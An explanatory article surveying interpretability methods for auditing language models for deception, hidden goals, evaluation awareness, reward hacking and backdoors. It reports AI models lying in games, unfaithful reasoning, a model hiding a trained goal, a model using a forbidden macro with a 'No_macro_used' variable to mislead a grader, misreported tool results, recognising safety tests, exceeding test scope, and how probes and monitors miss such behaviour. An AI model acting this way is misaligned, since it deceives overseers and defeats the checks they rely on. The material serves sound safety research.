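Timing matters most when an action is hard to undo. A company can hold an approval until the audit is finished, and can often reverse a bad merge that it catches early, but it cannot take back customer data that vulnerable code has leaked or a message that an agent has already sent. Auditing every input is therefore a safeguard only for decisions that can wait for the audit.

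### Lies that labelled features miss

An auditor can fail to recognize deception in the active features even when they know that the model is lying. *The Secret Agenda* (DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) showed this with a game based on *Secret Hitler*, in which players belong to hidden teams. Each model received a prewritten record of five rounds and the role of the Fascist Leader, who wins by being elected president. In the sixth round, other players asked the model directly which side it was on. The rules forbade lying, but nobody enforced them. All 38 models lied at least once.

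The researchers then examined some of these lies with Gemma Scope, a public set of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models. They selected features by their automatically generated labels, such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation". Most of these features were inactive during most of the lies. The only reliably active one had a label about secrecy.

The researchers tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by adjusting its features. They used a version of the game with snails and slugs in place of political parties, and tested over 100 features related to deception, concealment, identity and similar concepts. Their software could set each feature anywhere from −1 (completely suppressed) to +1 (maximised). When they set "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to either extreme, the slug leader still claimed to be a snail, although the same software could stop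 the model from mentioning bananas.

There were three exceptions:

- Suppressing three features together occasionally prevented the lie but severely damaged the text.
- Maximising a feature for "articles and linking words in formal declarations" produced guilty confessions that read like public apologies.
- Maximising "people falling for deception or trickery" could make the model lie on prompts where it otherwise told the truth.

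The last exception suggests that at least one labelled feature can contribute to lying, even though the model could lie without it. Adjusting the other features may have failed to stop the lies for several reasons. Most of the deception features in Gemma were already inactive, so suppressing them would change nothing. If several features in Llama could each produce the lie, adjusting them one at a time would not stop it. The labels may also be inaccurate, since a feature that is active when a model reads about a swindle need not be active when the model lies. These results are good evidence against trusting the labels, but they do not show that Llama has no features for lying.

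The experiment is also small, with between 2 and 30 trials per model. Grok 3 counts as one of the 38 models that lied because it lied in 2 of 10 trials. The prompt opens by telling the model to play ruthlessly to win, which DeLeeuw and colleagues acknowledge rules out conclusions about spontaneous deception.

A clearer pattern emerged from comparing all feature activations, without using the labels, on 149 prompts about insider trading. Plots of these activations separated responses that executed a trade from responses that refused. But the most distinctive features included ones for securities regulation, financial transactions and quantities in structured data. These features may have reflected how a prompt presented the trade. Executing a trade also isn't necessarily deceptive, because a model can make an illegal trade openly.

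### Sparse features compared with dense activations

An auditor can avoid feature labels by training a probe on examples of honest and deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) did this in *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes*, using the dense activations of Llama 3.3 70B, the model that kept lying in the snail game. One training set contrasted instructions to be honest with instructions to be deceptive, and the other used simple role-playing scenarios.

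A probe trained this way may learn to detect the instruction rather than the deception. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) tests this in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. When a prompt had told the model to deceive, the paper's detectors distinguished deceptive from truthful responses with an AUROC between 0.90 and 1.00. When the model deceived without being told to, which is the case that mostly interests an auditor, the AUROC fell to between 0.53 and 0.72. There were only 271 such cases for the smaller model and 122 for the larger, but the drop is too large to ignore.

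Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026), in *Beyond Liars' Bench*, tested whether sparse features make lies easier to detect. They passed activations from layer 31 of Gemma 2 27B through a dictionary of 131,072 features, then trained the same kinds of probe on the dense activations and on the features. This test gives the dictionary a better chance than the snail game did, because a probe can use any combination of features, whatever their labels.

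The training data were 1,000 examples from a dataset of fabrications, omissions and exaggerations. The researchers tested on four sets of lies from Liars' Bench, an existing benchmark. The table compares the AUROC of the simplest probe, logistic regression, with that of a reference probe trained on half of each test set and tested on the other half. The reference probe reads the activations after a follow-up question that asks the model whether it has just been deceptive, with the answer "No" already filled in.

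| Kind of lie | Dense | Sparse | Reference, dense | Reference, sparse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False claims about itself, such as being human | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Denying that it knows the user's gender | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Wrong answers to multiple-choice questions in a harmful context | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Denying that it knows how to do something dangerous | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 0.76 |

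Averaged over the four sets, the simple probe scored 0.50 with dense activations and 0.48 with sparse features, so it did no better than guessing with either. Other kinds of probe sometimes did slightly better with sparse features. The reference probes did about equally well with both, which suggests that the dictionary had kept most of the available information. The problem was that the differences between lies and truth in the training data did not carry over to the other settings.

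The score in the last row is worse than guessing, because a score below 0.5 means the probe tended to rate the honest answers as more deceptive than the deceptive ones. In Mistral Small 3.1, which has 24 billion parameters, the same probe scored only 0.14 at an early layer and 0.13 at a later one on this set. Reversing the probe's scores would have made it a good detector, but an auditor without labelled examples could not know when to reverse them. Moustafa and colleagues infer that the model represents a plain fabrication and a denial of dangerous knowledge in opposite ways. They acknowledge that differences between the training and test prompts probably contributed.

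The results also depended on which kinds of lies were used in training. At the later layer of Mistral, training only on omissions worked best for both kinds of lie in harmful contexts, and training only on fabrications worked best for false claims about the model itself. Training on the full mixture was never best. The study tested sparse features at only one layer and did no significance tests, so small differences such as 0.35 versus 0.31 may be noise.

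### When the label "lie" is itself in doubt

Testing a deception detector requires correctly labelled examples of deception. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently call strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. They compare many existing examples to a dog that whines at the door because whining gets it into the garden. The owner wrongly concludes that the dog needs the toilet, when it may only want to go outside. A sleeper agent may likewise have learned to respond to a particular year in its prompt without having anything like a plan to mislead its developers.

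Role-play raises a similar doubt about *The Secret Agenda*. A model that claims to be a snail may be playing the part it was given. Prompts can also change what a model treats as true, so a model that contradicts its earlier answer may be answering the new prompt honestly.

The denials of dangerous knowledge in Liars' Bench are another difficult case. The benchmark counts a response as deceptive if the model denies knowing how to perform a hazardous task when other tests show that it knows. The denial is false, but it may come from a trained habit of refusing. If refusals and fabrications work differently inside the model, a probe trained on fabrications could fail to detect the refusals without missing any strategic deception.

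Smith and colleagues do not think these problems make detection impossible. A detector trained on simple lies might work on strategic ones, but without reliable examples to test it on, nobody can show that it does. An inactive deception feature is therefore hard for an auditor to interpret, even when the model's statement is plainly false.

### Deception without a feature of its own

In *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* (2025), Angelou and Smith question the assumption behind the search so far, that deception corresponds to something that can be found in the model. They distinguish an algorithmic description, which covers how a network computes its output, from an intentional one, which explains its behaviour in terms of beliefs and goals. Features and circuits belong to the algorithmic description, whereas "deceptive" is an intentional term. Sometimes the two descriptions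 match closely, as when a single direction in a model controls whether it refuses, but there is no guarantee that they do for deception.

They illustrate this with an example from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and offices, then asks where the university is. The visitor has already seen it, because the university is the way those parts are organised. Someone who has understood every circuit behind a misleading answer and still asks for the deception circuit could be making the same mistake.

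Smith and colleagues give a more mechanical example from chess. In a discovered attack, a player moves one piece out of the way so that another piece behind it can attack. A program that searches through possible moves may play this tactic often without having any component that represents it, because each time the search finds that the move leads to a good position. Smith and colleagues use the example only to show that a regular pattern in behaviour need not have a shared internal cause, and they don't think language models work in exactly this way. They do expect the simpler forms of deception to have separate mechanisms for each case.

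In *Deep Deceptiveness* (2023), the AI safety researcher Nate Soares applies a similar idea to more capable systems. He writes that "deceptiveness is not a simple property of thoughts." If misleading people would help a system reach its goals, he argues, that is a fact about the world, and a good general problem-solver will tend to use such facts.

Soares tells a story about an AI that sends experiments to a biology lab. Its developers have trained it to stop any line of thought that looks deceptive. The AI notices that long instructions cause delays and treats the delays as a technical obstacle, when they actually occur because people are checking the instructions. It translates the situation into an abstract scheduling problem and finds a solution that happens to avoid careful checks. Looking for patterns in delays, simplifying a problem and searching for a better schedule are all useful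 steps that the AI also takes for innocent reasons, so an auditor who examined them one at a time would find no deception. Soares calls the story's details implausible, and it is a thought experiment rather than evidence about existing models.

Smith and colleagues discuss a real model that may be a simple case of this. Researchers trained it to summarise loan applications, rewarding it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities but penalising it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the other applicants more critically. The model could have planned to hide its reason, but it could also have simply learned to associate some nationalities with harsher wording. In the second case, the summary would still mislead its reader, but a complete graph would contain a path from nationality to criticism and nothing that represents concealment.

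The experiments with labels and probes do not show whether deception usually has a mechanism of its own. The reference probes in *Beyond Liars' Bench* detected some difference between honest and deceptive responses within each set of lies, while the probes trained on other lies mostly failed. We would expect these results if each kind of lie had its own mechanism, but also if a shared mechanism existed and the probes had learned superficial differences between the datasets.

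Internal evidence is still worth pursuing. Angelou and Smith suggest looking for the abilities that strategic deception requires, such as modelling what the user believes and predicting how the user will react. These abilities may have recognisable features even if deception does not, but a model also needs them to explain something honestly to a beginner. Models may also write out their plans. As of late 2025, Smith and colleagues thought this was mostly true of complex deception, but expected that more capable models might no longer need to.

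Auditors could also compare what a model represents as true with what it says. A feature that distinguishes true from false statements would help detect a lie, even if the model also used that feature for many other purposes. It would be less useful for detecting omissions, because every sentence in a review may be true even if the code reviewer praises the passing tests and doesn't mention a security hole.

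An auditor who suspects an omission can look for a feature that represents the missing fact. If a "security hole" feature was active but had no effect on the review, the model had detected the problem and left it out. Pruning would normally drop such a feature from the graph, so the auditor would have to search the full list of active features. Finding it would not prove deception, because the model might have left out the hole after judging it minor.

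Smith and colleagues recommend changing the situation in ways that would matter to a strategic deceiver. The auditor could submit the same code twice, once with a note that a security expert will check the review and once with a note that nobody will. If the model reports the hole only with the first note, carelessness becomes a less likely explanation. This result would still need follow-up tests, because mentioning a security expert might have prompted the model to focus more on security.

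## What audits of real models have found with these tools

Most detailed public accounts of such audits come from Anthropic, which has examined its own Claude models with attribution graphs since 2025 and with a wider set of tools since early 2026. The company also chooses which cases to publish. Its researchers have found faults and confirmed several of them by other means, but audits that found nothing are much weaker evidence.

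### Invented arithmetic and a hidden goal

In their 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues examined whether the steps a model writes down are the ones it takes. They asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5 and round down, which it could not work out without a calculator. In one version, the user said they had got 4 by hand. Haiku wrote that the cosine was 0.8, multiplied it by 5 and confirmed the answer of 4. In radians, the cosine is about 0.76, so the correct answer is 3.

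The graph for "0.8" contained a path from the 4 in the user's hint. Haiku had apparently worked backwards to the number that would give 4 when multiplied by 5, and interventions on the main features supported this reading. Without the hint, Haiku still gave a value for the cosine, but the graph showed no sign of a calculation.

The path from the user's suggested answer, 4, is good evidence of unfaithful reasoning, because the value of a cosine shouldn't depend on what the user suggests. Without the hint, Haiku probably guessed, but the error nodes could contain an undetected calculation.

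The hidden-goal case used a variant of Haiku that Anthropic had trained to exploit its reward model, the separate model that scores answers during training. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes the training. The variant first learned from invented documents about a fictional Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences supposedly shared by all reward models, such as a liking for chocolate in recipes. Anthropic then trained it to act on 47 of them and to hide that it was doing so.

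Lindsey and colleagues found that features for reward model biases were active on the token that opens the assistant's turn, even on ordinary requests. When the variant wrote a poem and added lines about the poem itself, the graph traced those lines to the bias features, and suppressing the features removed the lines. But the researchers already knew the variant's goal, so the result shows that they could find a mechanism they were looking for, which is easier than discovering one they didn't suspect.

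### Describing an activation in words

Attribution graphs and lists of features both depend on a dictionary whose entries somebody has to label. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed a tool that avoids this step. Their natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both copied from the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives a residual stream vector $h$ in place of a word and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The second, the reconstructor, sees only this text and tries to recover the vector. Writing $V$ for the verbaliser and $R$ for the reconstructor, training minimises

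$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - R(V(h)) \rVert^2$$

The researchers report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which compares this error with the error from always guessing the average vector $\bar{h}$:

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{L}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

Unmodified copies of the model produced nonsense, so the researchers first trained the verbaliser and the reconstructor on another Claude model's summaries of the text leading up to each activation. This gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward the verbaliser for text from which the reconstructor could recover the activation, and the FVE rose to between 0.6 and 0.8.

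This objective doesn't require the text to be true or even readable. The two models could have developed a private code, but paraphrasing the explanations, reordering them or translating them into French lowered the FVE only slightly. False details are a bigger problem. On a prompt for a rhyming couplet, one explanation quoted a line about a white jacket that was not in the prompt. The researchers found that explanations were right about general themes more often than about specifics, and a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens. They could check this only for claims about the text, because claims about the model's reasoning are much harder to verify.

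An NLA describes the whole vector, so it could pick up something that a dictionary has no feature for. But it leaves 20–40% of the variance unexplained. The verbaliser is also a large network, and it might infer things that the activation doesn't contain. Unlike a graph, an NLA can't show how one step leads to another, because it describes only one place in the model.

Activation oracles, a related tool, are language models trained to answer questions about an activation, such as whether the model is aware of being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained some and found that rewording a question could shift the scores by 10%. One oracle gave a made-up reason about memorable brand names when asked why a model had answered a question about bypassing electronic locks the way it did. A question also suggests an answer, so an NLA's unprompted mention of testing is better evidence than an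 oracle's "yes".

### Audits before release

Anthropic publishes a system card with each major model, describing its safety tests. In the February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic reported experimenting with activation oracles, attribution graphs and sparse autoencoder features as practical tools for its alignment assessment. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe two investigations from that audit in which they also used NLAs.

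In one case of misleading reporting, the researchers gave Opus an arithmetic problem with the answer 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. Opus reported 491 without mentioning the conflict, despite instructions to report results accurately. The NLA explanations suggested that Opus had worked out 491 before using the tool and then relied on that answer. An attribution graph supported this, because a feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the original problem and outweighed a feature for 92 on the tool's result.

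Two quite different methods agree, so this account is fairly convincing. The researchers also concluded that Opus had not planned to deceive anyone, because the explanations mentioned deception only at the token where it gave the wrong report. This second conclusion is only as reliable as the NLA's ability to detect such a plan.

The other investigation looked at why early versions of Opus sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the explanations kept mentioning the language Opus would switch to, long before it switched, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages. In one transcript, references to Russian appeared before the word "vodka" in the user's message, and Opus still answered in Russian when the researchers changed the drink to champagne. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a translated prompt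 with an untranslated reply, and they found such examples when they searched the training data.

This is about the strongest confirmation available in this field, because anyone with access can inspect the faulty data without relying on the NLA. In both investigations, however, somebody had already noticed strange behaviour and used the tools to explain it.

In the April 2026 audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the auditors also looked inside the model for problems that its text did not reveal. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of Anthropic's methods, describes using gradients to identify which features of a sparse autoencoder affected the output. The autoencoder was trained on activations from about two-thirds of the way through the model, and its features had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". Software can use features like these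 to screen training transcripts and select the ones a person should read. Passing such a screen is limited evidence of safety, because the autoencoder's set of features is incomplete and the labels can be misleading.

In an earlier audit, Anthropic monitored features after a model omitted concerning information about the company from its answers. That model's system card also discusses how the model internally conflated role-play with deception. If a model does this, a "deception" feature may be active during harmless fiction, and screening for it would produce false alarms.

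Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos Preview describes a training task that prohibited macros. The model used a macro anyway and put a variable named "No_macro_used", set to true, at the top of its script. Its written output gave no reason for this, but NLA explanations described the variable as a way to mislead a grader. The script proves that the model used a macro, but the evidence for its motive comes from the NLA explanations.

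Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a toy case to test whether NLA explanations correspond to anything that affects behaviour. A user asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the developer's instructions mentioned a reward for even ones. Opus nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers took an NLA explanation, changed "reward" to "penalty", converted both versions back into vectors and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. Opus then gave odd numbers much more often, and adding a random vector had less effect. But the behaviour depended on the size of the reward, and the researchers apparently could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

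### Unspoken suspicion of a test

A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only because it is being tested. In one of Anthropic's scenarios, Claude learns that an engineer is about to replace it and is having an affair, and researchers check whether it resorts to blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and did not say it suspected a test, but an NLA explanation read "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

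To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and flagged the transcript if any of the explanations referred to a test. Anthropic's shorter account of the work, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), gives a rate of 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding, although the model never voiced any suspicion. It was below 1% on real conversations that users had agreed to share for training.

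A rule that flags a transcript if any one of 50 explanations mentions a test is sensitive to rare errors. If one explanation in a thousand mentioned a test wrongly, the rule would flag $1 - 0.999^{50}$, or about 5%, of the transcripts it should not flag. The researchers tried the rule on 50 of Anthropic's own coding sessions, and it flagged two, both conversations about designing evaluations. On 10 of 16 evaluations, it flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and on 7 of those 10 the model never mentioned a test.

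Nobody can directly observe whether a model suspects a test, so the researchers also changed conditions that should make suspicion more or less likely. They steered the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the flagged share rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. When they rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, the share fell or stayed the same in every case, although several differences were small enough to be noise.

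These results support comparing the rates between tests, but the rates themselves could be too low. In the blackmail scenario, the model stated its suspicion that it was being tested in more transcripts than the NLA flagged. The 50 tokens often did not include the short passage where the model said this, and even explanations of tokens right next to that passage did not mention the suspicion. The model could therefore have recognised the test in a transcript that the NLA did not flag.

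By November 2026, Anthropic was using internal evidence to score whole transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2 on the method: an investigator with interpretability tools reviews each transcript, and a judge scores it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the internal evidence connects the suspicion to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

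As cheema objects, the card gives little or no estimate of whether suspicion made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. This matters most for transcripts in which the model behaved well. If it did so because it suspected a test, those transcripts are poor evidence of how it would behave in real use.

### A benchmark for finding hidden goals

In another test of the Haiku variant with the hidden goal, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used an auditor that did not know the goal. The auditor, an AI agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6, could question the variant and inspect its activations. It succeeded if its report established that the variant's odd habits exploited what the variant had learned about flaws in reward models.

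In earlier experiments, agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the variant, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The autoencoder may therefore have helped mainly by letting the agents search for incriminating text. In the new test, the researchers trained both the sparse autoencoder and the NLA only on generic data.

Anthropic reports that agents without access to the variant's training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time with other tools. In a typical win, the agent got the variant to put chocolate in a recipe, ran the NLA over the reply and found explanations that mentioned known reward model biases. The sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes, but none for the idea that connected the habits.

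The comparison has some complications:

- The NLA began as a copy of the variant, so it had already absorbed the invented documents. An NLA in a real audit would have the same advantage.
- The researchers broadened an earlier grading rule to give credit for evidence from inside the model. They considered the old rule unfair to such evidence.
- Agents that could search only the pretraining text often found the invented documents almost immediately, and an NLA did not help them.
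- NLAs helped agents explain habits but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

The choice of layer also mattered a great deal. The successful NLA was trained on a layer just before the middle of the model. NLAs trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the reward model. The NLA for Opus 4.6 was at the same relative depth, so a similar goal in Opus could in principle have gone unnoticed.

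We can estimate how much a clean result would mean at these success rates. Suppose an auditor thinks there is a 10% chance that a model has a hidden goal, and uses a method that finds such a goal 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. After one clean audit, the chance is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.85}{0.10 \times 0.85 + 0.90} \approx 0.086$$

The audit has lowered the probability that the model has the goal from 10% to 8.6%. Ten clean audits would lower it to about 2% if they failed independently of one another, but ten agents that use the same NLA at the wrong layer would probably all miss the same thing. Under these assumptions, a single audit that found the goal would establish that the model has it.

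### Explaining misbehaviour after it happens

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) investigates four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

Anthropic found three of the cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. In August, a fourth case, involving an early version of Opus 4.6, turned up in a set of transcripts with internet access that the scan had missed. The company then checked 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that showed any. This search found the same four cases and nothing similar or worse.

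Auditors can examine activations only on the transcripts that somebody selects, however good their tools become. The fourth incident happened in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until seven months later because it had looked in the wrong set of files.

In a separate incident, Claude Mythos 5 went beyond its task and affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines those runs. The company's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 had already raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents.

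### Automatic checks

Reading graphs by hand is slow, and two papers from May 2026 hand the job to software. Shen, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy*, try to detect written reasoning that doesn't reflect what the model computed. Tracing every token would take too long, so they select a few from each sentence, favouring tokens about which the model was uncertain and whose replacement would most change the rest of the reasoning. They trace a small attribution graph for these tokens and compress it into one vector $x_i$ per sentence. Then they link each sentence $i$ to every later sentence $j$ with the weight

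$$A_{ij} = \mathbb{1}[j = i+1] + \lambda \max(0, \cos(x_i, x_j))$$

The first term is 1 if the two sentences are neighbours and 0 otherwise. The second is larger when their vectors are more similar, and the constant $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. Shen and colleagues build a second network of sentences by the same rule, using the model's average activations on each sentence at one layer. The unfaithfulness score is the distance between the two networks, which takes into account both their vectors and their links.

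The method outperformed existing detectors on four datasets. But the labels in those datasets come from observable signs of unfaithfulness, so the test mostly covers cases that a careful reader could have caught without looking inside the model. The second network, which is supposed to represent the written reasoning, also comes from activations, so the score compares two descriptions of the model's internal state, and the text affects it only indirectly.

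*Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) examines models that receive retrieved documents along with a question. Guo and colleagues built attribution graphs for Llama 3 8B on three sets of questions that require combining several documents, using 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from each set. Graphs for correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and influence was less concentrated in a single node. Wrong answers relied more on early layers. Qwen3 8B showed similar differences. Guo and colleagues also used the shape of the graphs to build an error detector.

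Another language model graded the answers for correctness, which differs from faithfulness because a model can guess correctly or follow the documents faithfully to a wrong conclusion. For the code reviewer, a detector of this kind might flag approvals based on a superficial reading of the test report but miss a carefully reasoned approval that favoured a colleague.

Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a check that needs no graph. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task's designers intended, for example by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of attempts across three leading open models (Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max) and three benchmarks for agents. These figures are so high partly because they include attempts in which a model recognised the evaluation or reasoned about hidden tests.

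Goodfire's researchers computed a direction from a few simple, artificial code examples by subtracting the average activations on honest code from the average on hacks. The direction was also strongly active on ordinary web text about cheating on measurements, such as a passage about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests. This makes it less likely that the direction only reflects a quirk of the code examples. Probes based on such signals caught hacks that monitors of the models' written reasoning had missed, and they also worked on data unlike their training examples.

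As with backdoor alarms, false alarms matter more when the misbehaviour is rare. If a probe caught 90% of hacks and wrongly flagged 5% of honest attempts, about 95% of its alarms would be correct when half of attempts are hacks, but only about 15% when 1% are. For someone who wants to clear a model, the 10% of hacks that the probe misses matter most, and these could all be of one kind.

### New priorities and METR's review

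Anthropic's interpretability team used to aim mainly to understand neural networks fully, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey announced that the team now concentrates on work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. This includes monitoring for misalignment that models don't express in words and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. One reason is that newer models can do more without writing out their reasoning. Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. Another reason is the growing number of incidents that need explaining. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar move away from complete reverse-engineering a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

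So far, the tools have been best at explaining behaviour that somebody has already noticed, and the new priorities suit that use. But these priorities don't bring researchers closer to a complete account of a model, and a company would need something much closer to a complete account to rule out misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour broadly is "very unlikely". The argument combines experience with earlier models, experiments with training designed to produce misalignment, an analysis of the actual training and the results of the alignment assessment. Each of these alone supports only a conclusion of "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". The report also acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and that misalignment limited to certain contexts may be harder to find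 than it expects.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed this part of Anthropic's report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

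Jurkovic and colleagues' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were still limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and alignment training, and described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Some examples that the company left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

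## Checks that look beyond the single input

A code-review model that approves dangerous code whenever its input contains a secret phrase would pass every audit on inputs without that phrase. To find such a backdoor in advance, an auditor needs evidence beyond the activations on one ordinary prompt, such as the weights, an earlier version of the model, explanations of many other inputs, or a record of what normally causes the model's outputs.

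### Reading the weights directly

The weights are the same for every prompt, so two features have a fixed connection even when both are silent. The edges of an attribution graph combine this connection with the activations and attention patterns of one prompt. Ameisen and colleagues isolate the fixed part. They add up the vectors that a source feature $s$ contributes to the layers before a target $t$, and take the dot product with the direction $t$ responds to:

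$$V_{st} = \Big(\sum_{\ell_s \le \ell < \ell_t} W_{dec,s}^{\ell_s \to \ell}\Big)^T W_{enc,t}^{\ell_t}$$

This is the edge formula without the source's activation and with the identity matrix in place of the Jacobian, so it leaves out everything that travels through attention heads. It takes a trained transcoder and gives a global weight for every pair of features. An auditor could use these weights to look up what pushes the model towards "approve" without knowing the secret phrase, as long as the transcoder has learned a feature for that phrase.

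Addition is the clearest success so far. The researchers took all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100 and kept the features that were active on at least ten of them. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, most of the connections between these features made sense. Features for one of the numbers feed lookup features, which feed features for the result. One lookup feature, for example, represents a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. The graph for the single sum 36 + 59 had the same structure, and the global weights show that this structure holds for many sums.

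A short argument explains why the model needs the lookup features. A feature's pre-activation $h$ is a contribution from the first number plus a contribution from the second, so

$$h(1,4) + h(2,3) = h(1,3) + h(2,4)$$

If a feature for "the sum is 5" is above its threshold on both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be above it on 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, neither of which equals 5, so no feature can recognise a sum in one step. In the companion study, Lindsey and colleagues also used global weights to study refusal features in Haiku.

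The weights are much harder to read outside a narrow subject like addition. In the small model 18L, many of the strongest connections from a feature for naming a game led to features with no clear relation to games. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) calls such connections, which exist but serve no function in the model, interference weights. The paper explains them by superposition: a vector meant for one feature also overlaps slightly with the directions of others.

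Interference weights were the main reason for developing attribution graphs in the first place. If two features are never active together, the weight between them never appears in a graph. Someone who reads the weights directly has to filter them out. Ameisen and colleagues multiply each weight by a measure of how strongly the two features are active together:

$$V_{st}^{\mathrm{TWERA}} = \frac{\mathbb{E}[a_t a_s]}{\mathbb{E}[a_t]}\, V_{st}$$

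This removed many unrelated connections from the game feature and kept one to a feature for ultimate frisbee. But it also gave high scores to some connections with extremely small weights, and it handles inhibition badly, as do other filters based on co-occurrence.

A more direct test is to remove each weight and see whether the model gets worse. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) applied this test to a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*. They measured how much each weight changes the model's output (its effectiveness) and how much the loss rises without it (its helpfulness). In one example, the model has to finish the word "ACETYLCHOLINE" after the token "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" promotes the token "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. That weight can only do harm, but it is about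 a thousand times less effective than the most effective weights from the same token.

Filtering out ineffective weights helped, but still left too many to read. Writing out every connection separately turned the 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million weights. Removing the least effective 85% raised the loss by 0.07, from roughly 3.3, and left about 50 million weights. In a random sample, nearly half of the weights were helpful on average. An auditor who read only the weights that supply 90% of the total benefit would still have about 8 million to read, and this model is far too small to review code. Turner and colleagues suspect that better units would help more than better filters.

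A filter of this kind is also likely to remove a backdoor. The researchers estimated effectiveness on about 537 million tokens of training text. If the secret phrase does not occur in that sample, the connection it activates has no effect there, and the filter discards it along with the noise. Even weights that really are interference may not be safe to ignore. Olah and colleagues think they probably matter less for alignment but are not fully convinced, and they mention a hypothesis that interference is one cause of adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail).

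Cammarata is more optimistic in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. He argues that the field misread its classic evidence for superposition. Almost none of the last-layer neurons in InceptionV1, an early image model, were interpretable, but after ordinary improvements to the architecture, 99–100% of them were. If language models are similar, auditors may not need dictionaries. They would still have to deal with interference, though, because it occurs even between units whose meaning is undisputed, as in the weight from the token "IN" to the token "utions".

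### Comparing a model with its earlier version

In model diffing, an auditor compares a fine-tuned model, which developers have trained further for some purpose, with the base model it came from. Anthropic compares this to the "diff" tool that programmers use to see which lines changed in an update without rereading all the code. If fine-tuning added a backdoor, the two models differ even while the backdoor is dormant.

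Shone and Dunlap make the comparison neuron by neuron. A tool called the J-lens translates the vector that each neuron adds to the residual stream into words that the vector makes the model more likely to say. The method needs no dictionary or labelled examples. It works because fine-tuning seems to reuse neurons whose roles were fixed during pretraining.

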